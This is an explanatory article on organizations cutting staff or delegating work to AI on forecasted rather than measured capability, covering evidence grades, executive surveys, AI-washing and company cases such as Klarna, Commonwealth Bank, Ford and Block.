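# Delegating work to AI on forecasted rather than demonstrated capability

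## What it means to delegate on a forecast

Some organizations wait to hand work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system until they have measured how well it does that work. Others dismiss staff, stop hiring or commit budgets earlier, because they expect the system to become good enough. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) describes a survey of executives that suggests companies are already cutting headcount for this reason.

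In a hypothetical case, a building-supplies wholesaler receives 9,000 supplier invoices a month. Six clerks match the invoices to purchase orders and enter them in the accounts. Each invoice takes six minutes on average, so the work takes 900 hours a month, or 150 hours per clerk. A software vendor offers an AI system and projects that it will process 80% of the invoices without human involvement. The finance director calculates that this would save 720 hours a month, the work of nearly five clerks. The director dismisses four of the six and includes the saving in next year's budget.

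Suppose the same director decides on measurements instead. For six weeks the clerks work as before while the system processes copies of the same invoices, and a supervisor compares the two sets of entries. In the last two weeks, one clerk works from the system's output so that the office can time the checking. The system completes 60% of the invoices, 5,400 a month, well enough that a one-minute check suffices. It returns the other 3,600, and each takes a clerk seven minutes instead of six because a half-finished entry must be cleared first. Correcting the mistakes that the check misses, including calls to suppliers, takes another 60 hours a month. That leaves the clerks 570 hours of work a month: 90 on checks, 420 on returned invoices and 60 on corrections. The system saves 330 hours, the work of a little over two clerks, and the director leaves the next two vacancies unfilled.

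The director who acted on the projection has two clerks left, with 300 hours a month between them, to do 570 hours of work. The vendor may have been honest, since the 80% figure could be true of the invoices it tested or could come true with next year's release.

### Terms

Delegation here means giving a task to an AI system so that people no longer do it, or only check it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it similarly, as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that whoever delegates must also settle who is responsible and who answers for the outcome. For example, if the wholesaler's system pays a false invoice, someone must still explain the payment to the auditors.

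Demonstrated capability is performance that an organization has measured on its own task, under its working conditions, against a baseline. The baseline is the measured cost, speed and quality of the work before AI takes it over. For the wholesaler, it starts with six minutes an invoice and should include the clerks' own error rate. This definition excludes evidence that people commonly accept as proof. Results from neighboring tasks don't qualify, because they can differ widely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks. Results obtained under different working conditions don't qualify either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which doctors make better diagnoses with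 AI. Such a trial is evidence for the combination of model, doctors and workflow that the researchers tested, but not for the same model without the doctors.

Forecasted capability is performance that someone expects because of a vendor's claim, a test score, a trend or a judgment, but that nobody has measured on the task. Such a forecast may be correct, whereas capability overclaiming means stating that a system can do more, or do it more reliably, than the evidence shows. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) shows how often researchers claim value with or without validation. It covers 177 studies of medical AI, of which 133 had not validated their model's gain on outside data. About 86% of those 133 (a weighted figure) still claimed value beyond predictive performance, as did 91% of the 44 that had validated it. None of the studies tested its model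 prospectively, on new cases as they arrived.

An anticipatory cut is a reduction in staff or hiring that an employer makes because of what it expects AI to do. Not every layoff that a company blames on AI is an anticipatory cut. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, notes that some employers cut jobs to free money for developing and deploying AI. These employers also expect to benefit from AI, but they don't necessarily expect it to do the jobs they cut.

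### Grades of evidence

Several grades of evidence lie between a pure forecast and a full demonstration. The weakest is the vendor's claim, because the vendor has a product to sell and chooses the customer, the cases and the unit of measurement. A claim can still be informative, particularly if the vendor will sign a contract that makes payment depend on it, but a buyer cannot tell a careful claim from a careless one by reading it.

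A benchmark is useful for comparing AI systems because developers and evaluators score every system on the same fixed set of test tasks. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) object that the scores describe what a model can do in principle and leave out how people phrase their requests, work around the tool or ignore it. They ask what a reported "11% hallucination rate" (the share of answers in which a model makes something up) is a percentage of, and for whom and under which conditions it holds.

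Trend extrapolation takes a series of such scores and extends the line. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. An extrapolation is no better as evidence about today's system than the scores it is based on. It ranks above a single score here only because staffing decisions usually concern next year, and a single score doesn't show the pace of change. The estimated pace also seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,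 whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A pilot gathers evidence within the organization by having a few people use the system on some real work for a limited period. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which ranks evidence by how well it carries over to real use, puts pilots in the intended setting above both synthetic tests and benchmarks. Pilots still make systems look better than they are, because the participants are often volunteers, the vendor's engineers are on call, and managers tend to begin with the easy cases. Many pilots also lack a comparison, so the office learns that people liked the tool but not whether the work went faster.

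A side-by-side trial on real work supplies the comparison. One design is shadow running, as at the wholesaler, in which the system processes the same work as people and the organization only compares its output with theirs. This shows how good the output is without putting any customer at risk, but by itself it doesn't measure how long people will spend checking that output, or how carefully, once the work depends on it. Another design, which answers a somewhat different question, is to assign workers or cases at random to be with or without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such trials with benchmarks, which score a model's output and involve no randomly assigned people. A randomized trial takes more work to run than a benchmark, but its results are more directly relevant to deployment.

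Sustained operation, the highest grade, means months of measured performance in ordinary use. Over that time, rare failures appear, the year-end rush arrives, a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and a clerk stops reading closely after a hundred correct entries. *The Gold in Bias* also puts continuous monitoring in operation at the top of its ranking. But this evidence arrives after the organization has delegated the work, and if the vendor has since replaced the model, part of the evidence applies only to the old model.

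### Three gaps

The expectation gap is the difference between the benefit predicted before deployment and the benefit measured after it. At the wholesaler, it is 720 hours minus 330, or 390 hours a month. A single figure like this combines several different errors, and arguments about AI at work often go wrong because each side has a different error in mind.

One gap is between today's model and next year's, and forecasters have often underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model was then at about five hours. In February a new model measured roughly 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecast looked much too low,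 and the revised guess was over 100 hours. A manager who assumes that a system's present failures are permanent is also making a forecast, and in this case it would have been less accurate than Cotra's.

There is also a gap between performance on a test and performance in the workplace, which would exist even if models never improved. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, and gives three reasons. The human times come from people new to the task, such as a fresh hire or a contractor, who are slower than experienced staff. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. A 50% horizon also does not mean an even chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,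 the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer cannot tell from the horizon which of these groups its own task falls into.

The size of this gap is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based task lengths, at 80% success, with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work, and finds the former 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had to reconstruct the benchmark-based lengths from a general capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a discrepancy that large would remain even after substantial correction. METR has been working to make its tests more like real work, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on an enlarged set of evaluations. Some of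 the new tasks require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The last gap is between gross time saved and net benefit, which is the gain from AI after subtracting checking, correction, integration and the harm from errors. A system can do well in the workplace and still provide less net benefit than expected. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) notes that projections rarely account for the work of checking, and that vendors and evaluators often measure different things. Microsoft advertised five minutes saved per patient encounter for a tool that drafts doctors' notes. A study of 99 clinicians found about 46 seconds less documentation time per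 patient, and more time in the records system after hours. Part of the difference may arise because "minutes saved per encounter" can cover more than documentation, but the extra after-hours work does reduce the net benefit.

The practical reason to distinguish these gaps is that progress in AI closes them at different rates. Suppose next year's release reaches 80% on the wholesaler's own invoices, as the vendor projected. The gross saving is 720 hours. Checking 7,200 invoices takes 120 hours, clearing half-finished entries on the remaining 1,800 takes 30, and repairs, at the old rate, take 80. The net saving is 490 hours, the work of a little over three clerks. The director who dismissed four on the projection would be short of staff even though the capability forecast came true. Closing the rest of the gap would take a system reliable enough to go unchecked, which the vendor did not forecast.

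### How hard each commitment is to undo

Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how one delegates it. Sending an email or deleting a database, for example, is harder to reverse than drafting an email. The decision to delegate can also be reversible or irreversible. It is reversible as long as the organization can return the task to people at a cost and delay it can bear, and irreversible once the people, skills or records needed to do so are gone. A delegated task can have irreversible results even when the decision to delegate it is reversible. The wholesaler may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster, but it could still take back the job of paying invoices tomorrow if the clerks are still there.

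Decisions to act on a forecast differ mostly in how easily they can be reversed. A mandate to use AI is the easiest to undo, because management can withdraw it with a memo and the staff who know the old way of working are still there. A budget that books savings in advance is almost as easy to change on paper. In practice it tends to be harder to reverse, since a manager whose payroll budget has already shrunk has to find the savings somewhere, whether the system works or not.

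A company can end a hiring freeze in a day, but the effects accumulate. New recruits need months to learn the work, and later hiring doesn't replace the people who would by then have had two years' experience. *Don't hide behind AI to trim your belly fat*, from the analyst blog Horses for Sources, makes this point about entry-level jobs, which serve partly to train future senior staff. A freeze therefore grows from a mild commitment into a severe one if it lasts several years. Cancelling a contract with an outside supplier, such as a translation agency or a call center, usually falls somewhere in between, depending largely on whether the supplier has kept the people who knew the account and whether a competitor could take over.

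Layoffs are the hardest forecast-based decisions to reverse. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, by Hoque, Davenport and Scade, reports that early AI-driven layoffs have exposed gaps in organizational knowledge. An employer tends to find such gaps only after the person who filled them has left. That person may also set conditions for returning. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey by SHL, a talent assessment company, of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Of the workers whom an employer had replaced with AI and then asked to return, 51% said they would want a substantial pay rise and 42% assurances about their future security. Stan's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to reverse half of AI layoffs quietly, offshore or at lower wages.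 That refills the position without bringing back what the former employee knew. Layoffs also affect the employees who stay. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analyzed millions of employee reviews and found that job cuts worsen employees' attitudes to AI, which are among the strongest predictors of whether a firm that uses AI becomes more productive. If they are right, an anticipatory layoff makes the forecast behind it less likely to come true.

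### What a forecast can carry

Planning on a forecast can still be reasonable. The wholesaler orders timber for the spring before any builder has asked for it, and a firm that waited for proof of demand would have empty shelves in April. AI developers also plan on forecasts. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met the goal on time.

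Waiting also has drawbacks. An office that insists on a year of sustained operation before it changes anything may spend that year training clerks for work that is about to disappear, and the model it has evaluated so thoroughly may be obsolete by the end. Whether a forecast justifies a commitment depends on how much the organization would lose if the forecast were wrong, and on whether it would notice the error while it could still go back. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks differ in how much effort it takes to verify the result. When checking takes a lot of effort, errors come to light late, perhaps after the people who could have taken the work back have left.

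The wholesaler could reasonably rely on the vendor's projection alone to buy a short license, clean up its supplier records, time its clerks to get a baseline, and leave a vacancy open for a quarter. If the projection proves wrong, the wholesaler has lost a few months' fees and some overtime. Dismissing four clerks is a much bigger commitment, so the director could set a deployment gate, a decision point at which delegation may go ahead only if someone has produced specified evidence. The director can then include the vendor's forecast in next year's plan but keep the clerks on the payroll until the measurements are in.

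## Executive surveys: how often staffing decisions run ahead of results

Many executives report doing what the hypothetical wholesaler's first director did. In December 2025, Davenport and Srinivasan asked 1,006 executives how AI had affected headcount at their organizations. According to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate reductions in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI. Only 2% had made large reductions related to AI they had actually implemented.

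### What the 2% means

The last figure, 2%, is the share of organizations that made large cuts after implementing AI. People often misread it as the share of AI-related cuts that were based on results. A press release, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), makes this misreading more likely. The "thirty times" comes from dividing 60%, the share that made anticipatory cuts, low to moderate as well as large, by that 2%. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten to one, which is still rough because 2% of this sample is about twenty executives.

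If each executive gave one answer, between about 3% and 15% of the organizations in this sample that made AI-related cuts made them after implementing AI. The quoted answers add up to 91%, and the remaining 9% must include smaller cuts after implementation, no change, and "don't know". If none of that 9% cut staff, 2 of every 62 organizations that made AI-related cuts did so after implementation, or about 3%. If all of them made smaller cuts after implementation, the figure is 11 of 71, or about 15%. Either way, most of the organizations that made cuts did so in anticipation of AI.

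The figures also differ between sources. The survey answers, as Work Forward quotes them, give 60% for headcount reductions alone and 89% when slower hiring is included. HRTech Cube's *Study*, which reproduces the text of the release, reports that "nearly 90%" of organizations are reducing or freezing hiring in anticipation of AI. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, puts that share at "almost 60%". Hoque and colleagues, including Davenport, apply the 60% to layoffs and reduced hiring together.

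The survey also doesn't quite separate forecasted from demonstrated capability. An organization can implement a system and dismiss people without measuring anything, so some of the 2% may also have acted on a forecast. An executive who had run a careful pilot and expected the result to hold elsewhere might well have answered "in anticipation". ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* reports that 45% of these executives saw a "great deal" of value from AI and another 45% saw moderate value. But half named analytical AI, such as forecasting and pricing models, as the most valuable kind, and only 9% named generative AI. Of all the executives, 44% found generative AI's return the hardest to measure.

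### A larger survey that finds almost no effect so far

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI adoption had affected employee numbers and sales per employee, their measure of productivity, over the past three years, and how executives expected it to affect both over the next three. Executives chose among five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted each large effect (more than 5%) as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%, so the decimals in the results deserve little weight.

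About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment so far, and 89% reported none on productivity. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce jobs by 0.7% over the next three years. The productivity forecast is about five times the average gain they reported for the previous three years. Most executives (63%) expected no effect on jobs, while 26% expected a reduction. British firms that expected to employ fewer people said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less.

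The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 employees in the United States, who forecast on average that AI would raise employment at their own firms by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%. American executives, by contrast, forecast 1.2% fewer jobs and 2.3% more productivity. Executives know more about hiring plans, and employees know more about what the work involves, so it isn't obvious which group to believe.

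Past forecasts give some reason to believe the executives. Those on the British and American panels have for years forecast their firms' sales and employment one year ahead, and Yotzov and colleagues find that these forecasts help predict what happened. In one set of comparisons, though, the forecasts were too extreme, since firms whose executives forecast ten points more growth than others later reported only about five points more. The forecasts also concerned total growth over a year, which is easier to forecast than the separate contribution of a new technology over three years.

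### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

In the first survey, 60% of executives report having cut staff because of AI, while in the second, fewer than 10% report any effect on employment in either direction. Much of the difference could come from wording. If the wholesaler's director dismisses four clerks a month before the invoice system arrives, Davenport and Srinivasan would count a reduction in anticipation of AI. But if asked how the *adoption* of AI had affected headcount, the director could truthfully answer that it hadn't yet.

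The two surveys also count different things. Yotzov and colleagues ask about total headcount, so a company that dismisses fifty clerks and hires fifty engineers would report no change. The quoted answers in the other survey count reductions even if the company added jobs elsewhere, and "low to moderate" may include quite small ones.

Sampling probably contributes too. Yotzov and colleagues use standing panels of unpaid members, and staff at the Atlanta Fed, which runs the American panel, verify who the respondents are. The paper cites research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of the respondents to paid online surveys of narrow groups. The Return on AI Institute's release gives the job level, countries and industries of the executives it surveyed but not how it recruited them. People who agree to answer a long questionnaire about the value of AI may also work at companies that are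 doing more with it than most.

Firm size explains less than it first seems to. Large companies expect more cuts, but Yotzov and colleagues already give large employers more influence by weighting results by employment in three of the four countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 American finance executives from a project of Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks. Executives at both large firms (at least 500 workers) and smaller ones estimated AI's average effect on total employment in 2025 at about 0.01%. For 2026, those at large firms expected a fall of 0.7% and those at smaller firms a slight rise. Weighted to represent the economy, that comes to about 502,000 fewer jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of employment.

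In other surveys with broad samples, few firms have cut staff too. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026) cites an official British survey in which 4% of the firms using AI had reduced headcount. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* reports that in August 2025 the New York Fed found layoffs at only 1% of the service firms using AI in its region. Another 12% had hired fewer people because of AI, and 11% had hired more. The central-bank panels are therefore more reliable than the Davenport and Srinivasan survey for estimating how many companies are cutting staff. That survey is more useful for estimating how often the companies that are cutting do so in anticipation of AI rather than because they have implemented it.

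Press reports can overstate what the finance executives said. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, gets the ninefold increase by dividing the expected loss of 502,000 jobs by the 55,000 layoffs that employers publicly attributed to AI in 2025. The first number is a forecast of the fall in net employment, which includes vacancies left open, while the second counts announced layoffs. The article also reports that 44% of the executives plan AI-related job cuts. But Baslandze and colleagues asked which roles and responsibilities AI would replace, and the 44% are those whose written answers indicated some replacement, which could include handing a responsibility to AI and keeping the employee who had it.

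### Whether the cuts follow the returns

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports that 80% of those who had piloted AI or other autonomous technology had also reduced their workforce. Companies with high returns made cuts at nearly the same rate as those with small or negative returns. If employers waited for results, the companies that gained most from AI would presumably be the ones cutting most. CIO (2026) adds that Gartner ran the survey in late 2025 and that the average reduction was between 1% and 15%.

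The 80% figure doesn't establish how often AI led to cuts, because most companies of that size probably shed staff somewhere in a typical year, and a reduction that follows a pilot isn't necessarily caused by it. The lack of correlation between cuts and returns is more informative. It suggests that something other than measured returns determined which companies cut staff, although the returns here are the executives' own assessments. Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin concludes that the value doesn't come from layoffs. The data are consistent with that view, but also with cuts producing returns two years later, or with some companies cutting too much and others too little.

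Baslandze and colleagues found that finance executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers suspect that revenue lags behind real improvements. Whatever the reason, an executive who reports that AI has already made the company more productive may be giving an impression that the accounts don't yet support.

Company records avoid some of these problems. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes the study of employee reviews cited above, which also covers five years of AI investments and layoff announcements at American public companies. Announcements of AI investment and of job cuts caused by AI became more frequent together. Both rose while AI was constantly in the news, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one led to the other. But some companies began laying people off *before*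 they invested, to free up money for AI, so those layoffs came before the systems could have produced any results.

Ma and his colleagues also analyzed how managers talked about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls. The tone was consistently optimistic and had no significant relationship to productivity. This is compatible with the track record that Yotzov and colleagues report, because a finance chief has little reason to skew a forecast of next year's sales for a central bank, whereas executives on an earnings call are partly trying to sell the company to investors and analysts. Investors and board members who want to know what AI will do for a company should probably give little weight to how enthusiastic its managers sound.

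### What happened to last year's forecasts

In the summer of 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed executives and employees at organizations using AI, and 32% expected it to shrink the workforce over the next year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the following May and June, 14% said AI had contributed to a decline and two thirds reported little or no change. The result was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in who took part cannot explain the difference.

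The second survey began about ten months after the first, so the forecasts had slightly less than a full year to come true, but a few more weeks would hardly have doubled the number who reported cuts. The surveys also count respondents rather than jobs, and a few very large cuts could matter more than many small ones. Still, this is the most direct test the surveys offer, and most of the expected cuts did not happen on time. Respondents did not become more cautious as a result, and in 2026, 39% expected a decline over the coming year. If expectations come true at the same rate as before, about 17% will report one.

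British executives also now expect AI to reduce employment more than they did in early 2025. They then expected it to lower employment at their firms by 0.8% over three years, and by the turn of the year they expected 1.4%. They may be right to revise, because AI improved a great deal in those months and a forecast that was wrong for 2025 could be right for 2027. But a company needs more than better models before it can operate with fewer people, and the McKinsey respondents who overestimated the cuts had also seen a year of rapid improvement.

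The share of executives who expect cuts depends heavily on the question. In early 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked 100 chief executives of large American companies about their plans for the year. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% planned to reduce their workforce because of AI investments, while 55% expected AI to increase hiring. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that the consultancy Mercer found 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to lead to "at least some" headcount reduction within two years. Both surveys could be accurate, because a company that closes one small team and opens two larger ones belongs in both the 55% and the 99%.

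Reports from the last months of 2026 are consistent with McKinsey's forecast. Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026) covers an October survey by the accounting firm EY in which chief executives expected to grow with fewer people. Woollacott's *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (December 2026) reports Gartner research indicating that many companies fund AI initiatives by cutting staff. Ma had found the same sequence in company announcements.

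### AI as a pretext

Some executives may be blaming AI for cuts they made for quite different reasons, a practice usually called "AI washing". Robert Armstrong, writing in the Financial Times and quoted by Work Forward, argued that blaming AI sounds better than admitting that a company is protecting its profit margins, and is politically safer than blaming tariffs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he thought AI was displacing some workers too. Hoque and colleagues go further and describe "many" layoff announcements as AI washing.

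Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had slowed American payroll growth by only about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, including jobs that employers never filled. That is small compared with the publicity about AI job losses. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced layoffs, found that AI was the leading reason employers gave in both March and April 2026. Yet the firm counted 617,189 announced American job cuts through October, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). If employers were relabeling ordinary cuts, we would expect AI's share to grow even as the total shrank, but this pattern is weak evidence of relabeling because the total depends on much besides AI.

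A well-known study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimates that generative AI has reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the most exposed occupations. The Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet object that half of these losses had appeared by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They consider it implausible that companies across the country had already redesigned their work and installed systems to replace junior staff. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI was already doing the work, but a weaker one to the idea that companies cut jobs in anticipation, since a company can stop hiring juniors based on a demonstration, before it has a working system.

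If companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs, the obvious audience is investors. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* argues that the stock market rewards layoffs that a company presents as the result of AI productivity, and that technology executives describe them that way for this reason. Ma's figures don't show such a reward as a general rule. The average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero, and in more than half of the cases it was negative or negligible, although a few companies, such as the payments firm Block, saw a jump. Executives could still be trying to please investors. They may expect a reward that rarely comes, or they may have avoided the fall in the share price that a plainer explanation would have caused. Testing the second possibility would require comparing these layoffs with similar ones that companies did not attribute to AI.

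Executives also change their public explanations to suit the audience. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) describes executives moving from boasts about how much labor AI could replace toward more careful language, as they try to satisfy investors without alarming staff. In the same year, the share of McKinsey's respondents expecting cuts rose from 32% to 39%. Company announcements are therefore a poor guide to what managers expect, and a count based on them could rise or fall because executives changed how they talk about AI.

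Some companies that attribute job cuts to AI are referring to systems they already use. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* reports that when Hewlett Packard Enterprise eliminated 2,500 jobs, AI agents were already displacing workers in its finance department. AI was therefore probably not just a pretext, but the agents may have accounted for only a fraction of the cuts. A company can also have more than one reason for the same cuts. When Block cut nearly half its staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented the cuts as a bet on where AI was heading and also said that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic.

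An executive survey can't separate these motives. A chief executive who cut staff to protect margins, one who needed cash for data centers and one who sincerely expected AI to take over the work could all report a reduction "in anticipation of AI". Investors don't see the answers to a confidential questionnaire, but an executive who has given one explanation in public for six months may well repeat it in private. CBS News also describes companies that delay recruitment while they work out how AI will change their staffing needs. That is closer to waiting for evidence than to acting without it, but a survey that asks only about reduced hiring would count it as anticipation.

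To find out why a company cut staff, researchers would need to know what information its managers had when they decided. A survey cited by Hoque and colleagues comes close. It covered 600 human-resources leaders who had made AI-driven layoffs, and nearly a quarter admitted that nobody had tested the business case first. The other three quarters had not necessarily measured the system's performance, because a business case can consist entirely of forecasts, such as the 720 hours of savings in the one the wholesaler's first director had.

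Surveys are much better at recording what executives expect and, if the question stays the same, at showing later whether they were right. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. The three-year forecasts that British executives gave in early 2025 can be checked in early 2028, and those from executives in all four countries around the end of that year.

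## Case reports: companies that delegated early and what followed

Executive surveys leave out what a company knew when it delegated the work and what it did once the system was running. Case reports can fill in some of this. Most of the cases below only partly fit the story that press accounts tend to tell, in which a company replaces people with AI, regrets it and hires them back.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, expected a chatbot to make customer service much cheaper, and had some measurements to support this. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant built with OpenAI, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled two thirds of customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. By the company's account, customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and problems took under two minutes to resolve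 instead of eleven.

Few companies publish a baseline, so this was better evidence than usual, but it covered only a month. The comparison probably made the chatbot look better than it was, because quick questions are the easiest to automate and would have taken a person less than eleven minutes too. Average satisfaction can also hide serious failures. If a chatbot handles 95 of 100 chats well and the other five concern fraud or a disputed debt, the average may barely change even if those five customers get no help.

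Klarna relied on the chatbot for more and more of the work, then began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Bussewitz reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs. The correction seems to have been modest. A Klarna spokesperson told Hong (*‘AI rebounding’*, 2026) that the company was directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases. Nothing in that account suggests that Klarna took routine chats back from the chatbot.

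### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, expecting a voice bot to answer enough calls to make them unnecessary. The bank said the bot had already reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represented the staff, disputed this and said calls were increasing.

Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (2026) reports that calls increased afterwards, staff worked overtime, and managers answered phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that its assessment had left out relevant considerations, and withdrew all 45 redundancies.

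Al Habtoor Research Centre blames the rise in calls on the bot, which it says could not handle complex calls at the volume required. That is plausible, since customers whose problems remain unsolved call again. But calls to a bank also rise for unrelated reasons, and only a count of repeat calls from the same customers would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the bank was wrong to treat a fall in calls over some weeks as a lasting fall in its staff's work. Reversing the decision was fairly easy because only about a month had passed and the bank could still offer people their old jobs.

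### Ford

In Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, says the company mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Neither Poon nor the chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, mentions any test that supported this belief. Galhotra says only that Ford relied "more and more on automated quality systems" and did not get the results it wanted.

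It is less clear what Ford cut. The Next Web (2026) reports that experienced engineers left before they could pass their knowledge on to the systems, and that Poon was vague about why they left. Ford did dismiss several hundred engineers and other salaried staff in June 2023, but Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) attributes those dismissals to cost and the move to electric vehicles. So Ford delegated work to AI based on a forecast, but there is little evidence that it cut staff because it expected AI to replace them.

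Ford's quality was certainly poor. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In July 2025, Ford set an industry record for recalls in a single year, with 90. These figures don't show how much of this was due to automated checks, because a recall can concern a part that engineers designed many years earlier.

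Ford responded by bringing in 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. It did this over three years, though many reports date it to June 2026, when Ford announced it. The effort must therefore have begun at around the time of the 2023 cuts, which doesn't fit the story that Ford fired its inspectors, watched AI fail and then called them back. The veterans run mandatory design reviews, train younger staff and have reprogrammed the AI tools. Ford also kept the AI, including a system that uses smartphone cameras to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line. That system now runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras.

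In June 2026 JD Power (2026), a market-research firm, ranked Ford first among mass-market brands for initial quality, up from tenth the year before. The whole industry improved that year, but that can't explain a rise in rank. The ranking can't show how much of the rise came from the engineers, the cameras or other causes, and it covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in the United States. Galhotra expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones, but would not say when.

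### Block

Block announced staff cuts in February 2026. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* puts the cuts at more than 4,000 people, about 40% of the staff, leaving just under 6,000. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using the AI tools Block was building could do more and do it better, but the company published little evidence about the work itself when it announced the cuts.

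Alongside this claim, Block reported that quarterly gross profit had risen 24% to $2.87 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It earned that profit with more than 10,000 employees, so the figure doesn't show whether 6,000 could keep the business going with AI. Block had also been trying to shrink for other reasons. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged (Mason, *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet*). Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported cuts that could have affected about 1,000 people, so some of the 4,000 might well have lost their jobs without AI.

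Fortune (2026) reported that the shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the day after the announcement. Investors were reacting to the plan, since nobody could yet have seen how the smaller company performed.

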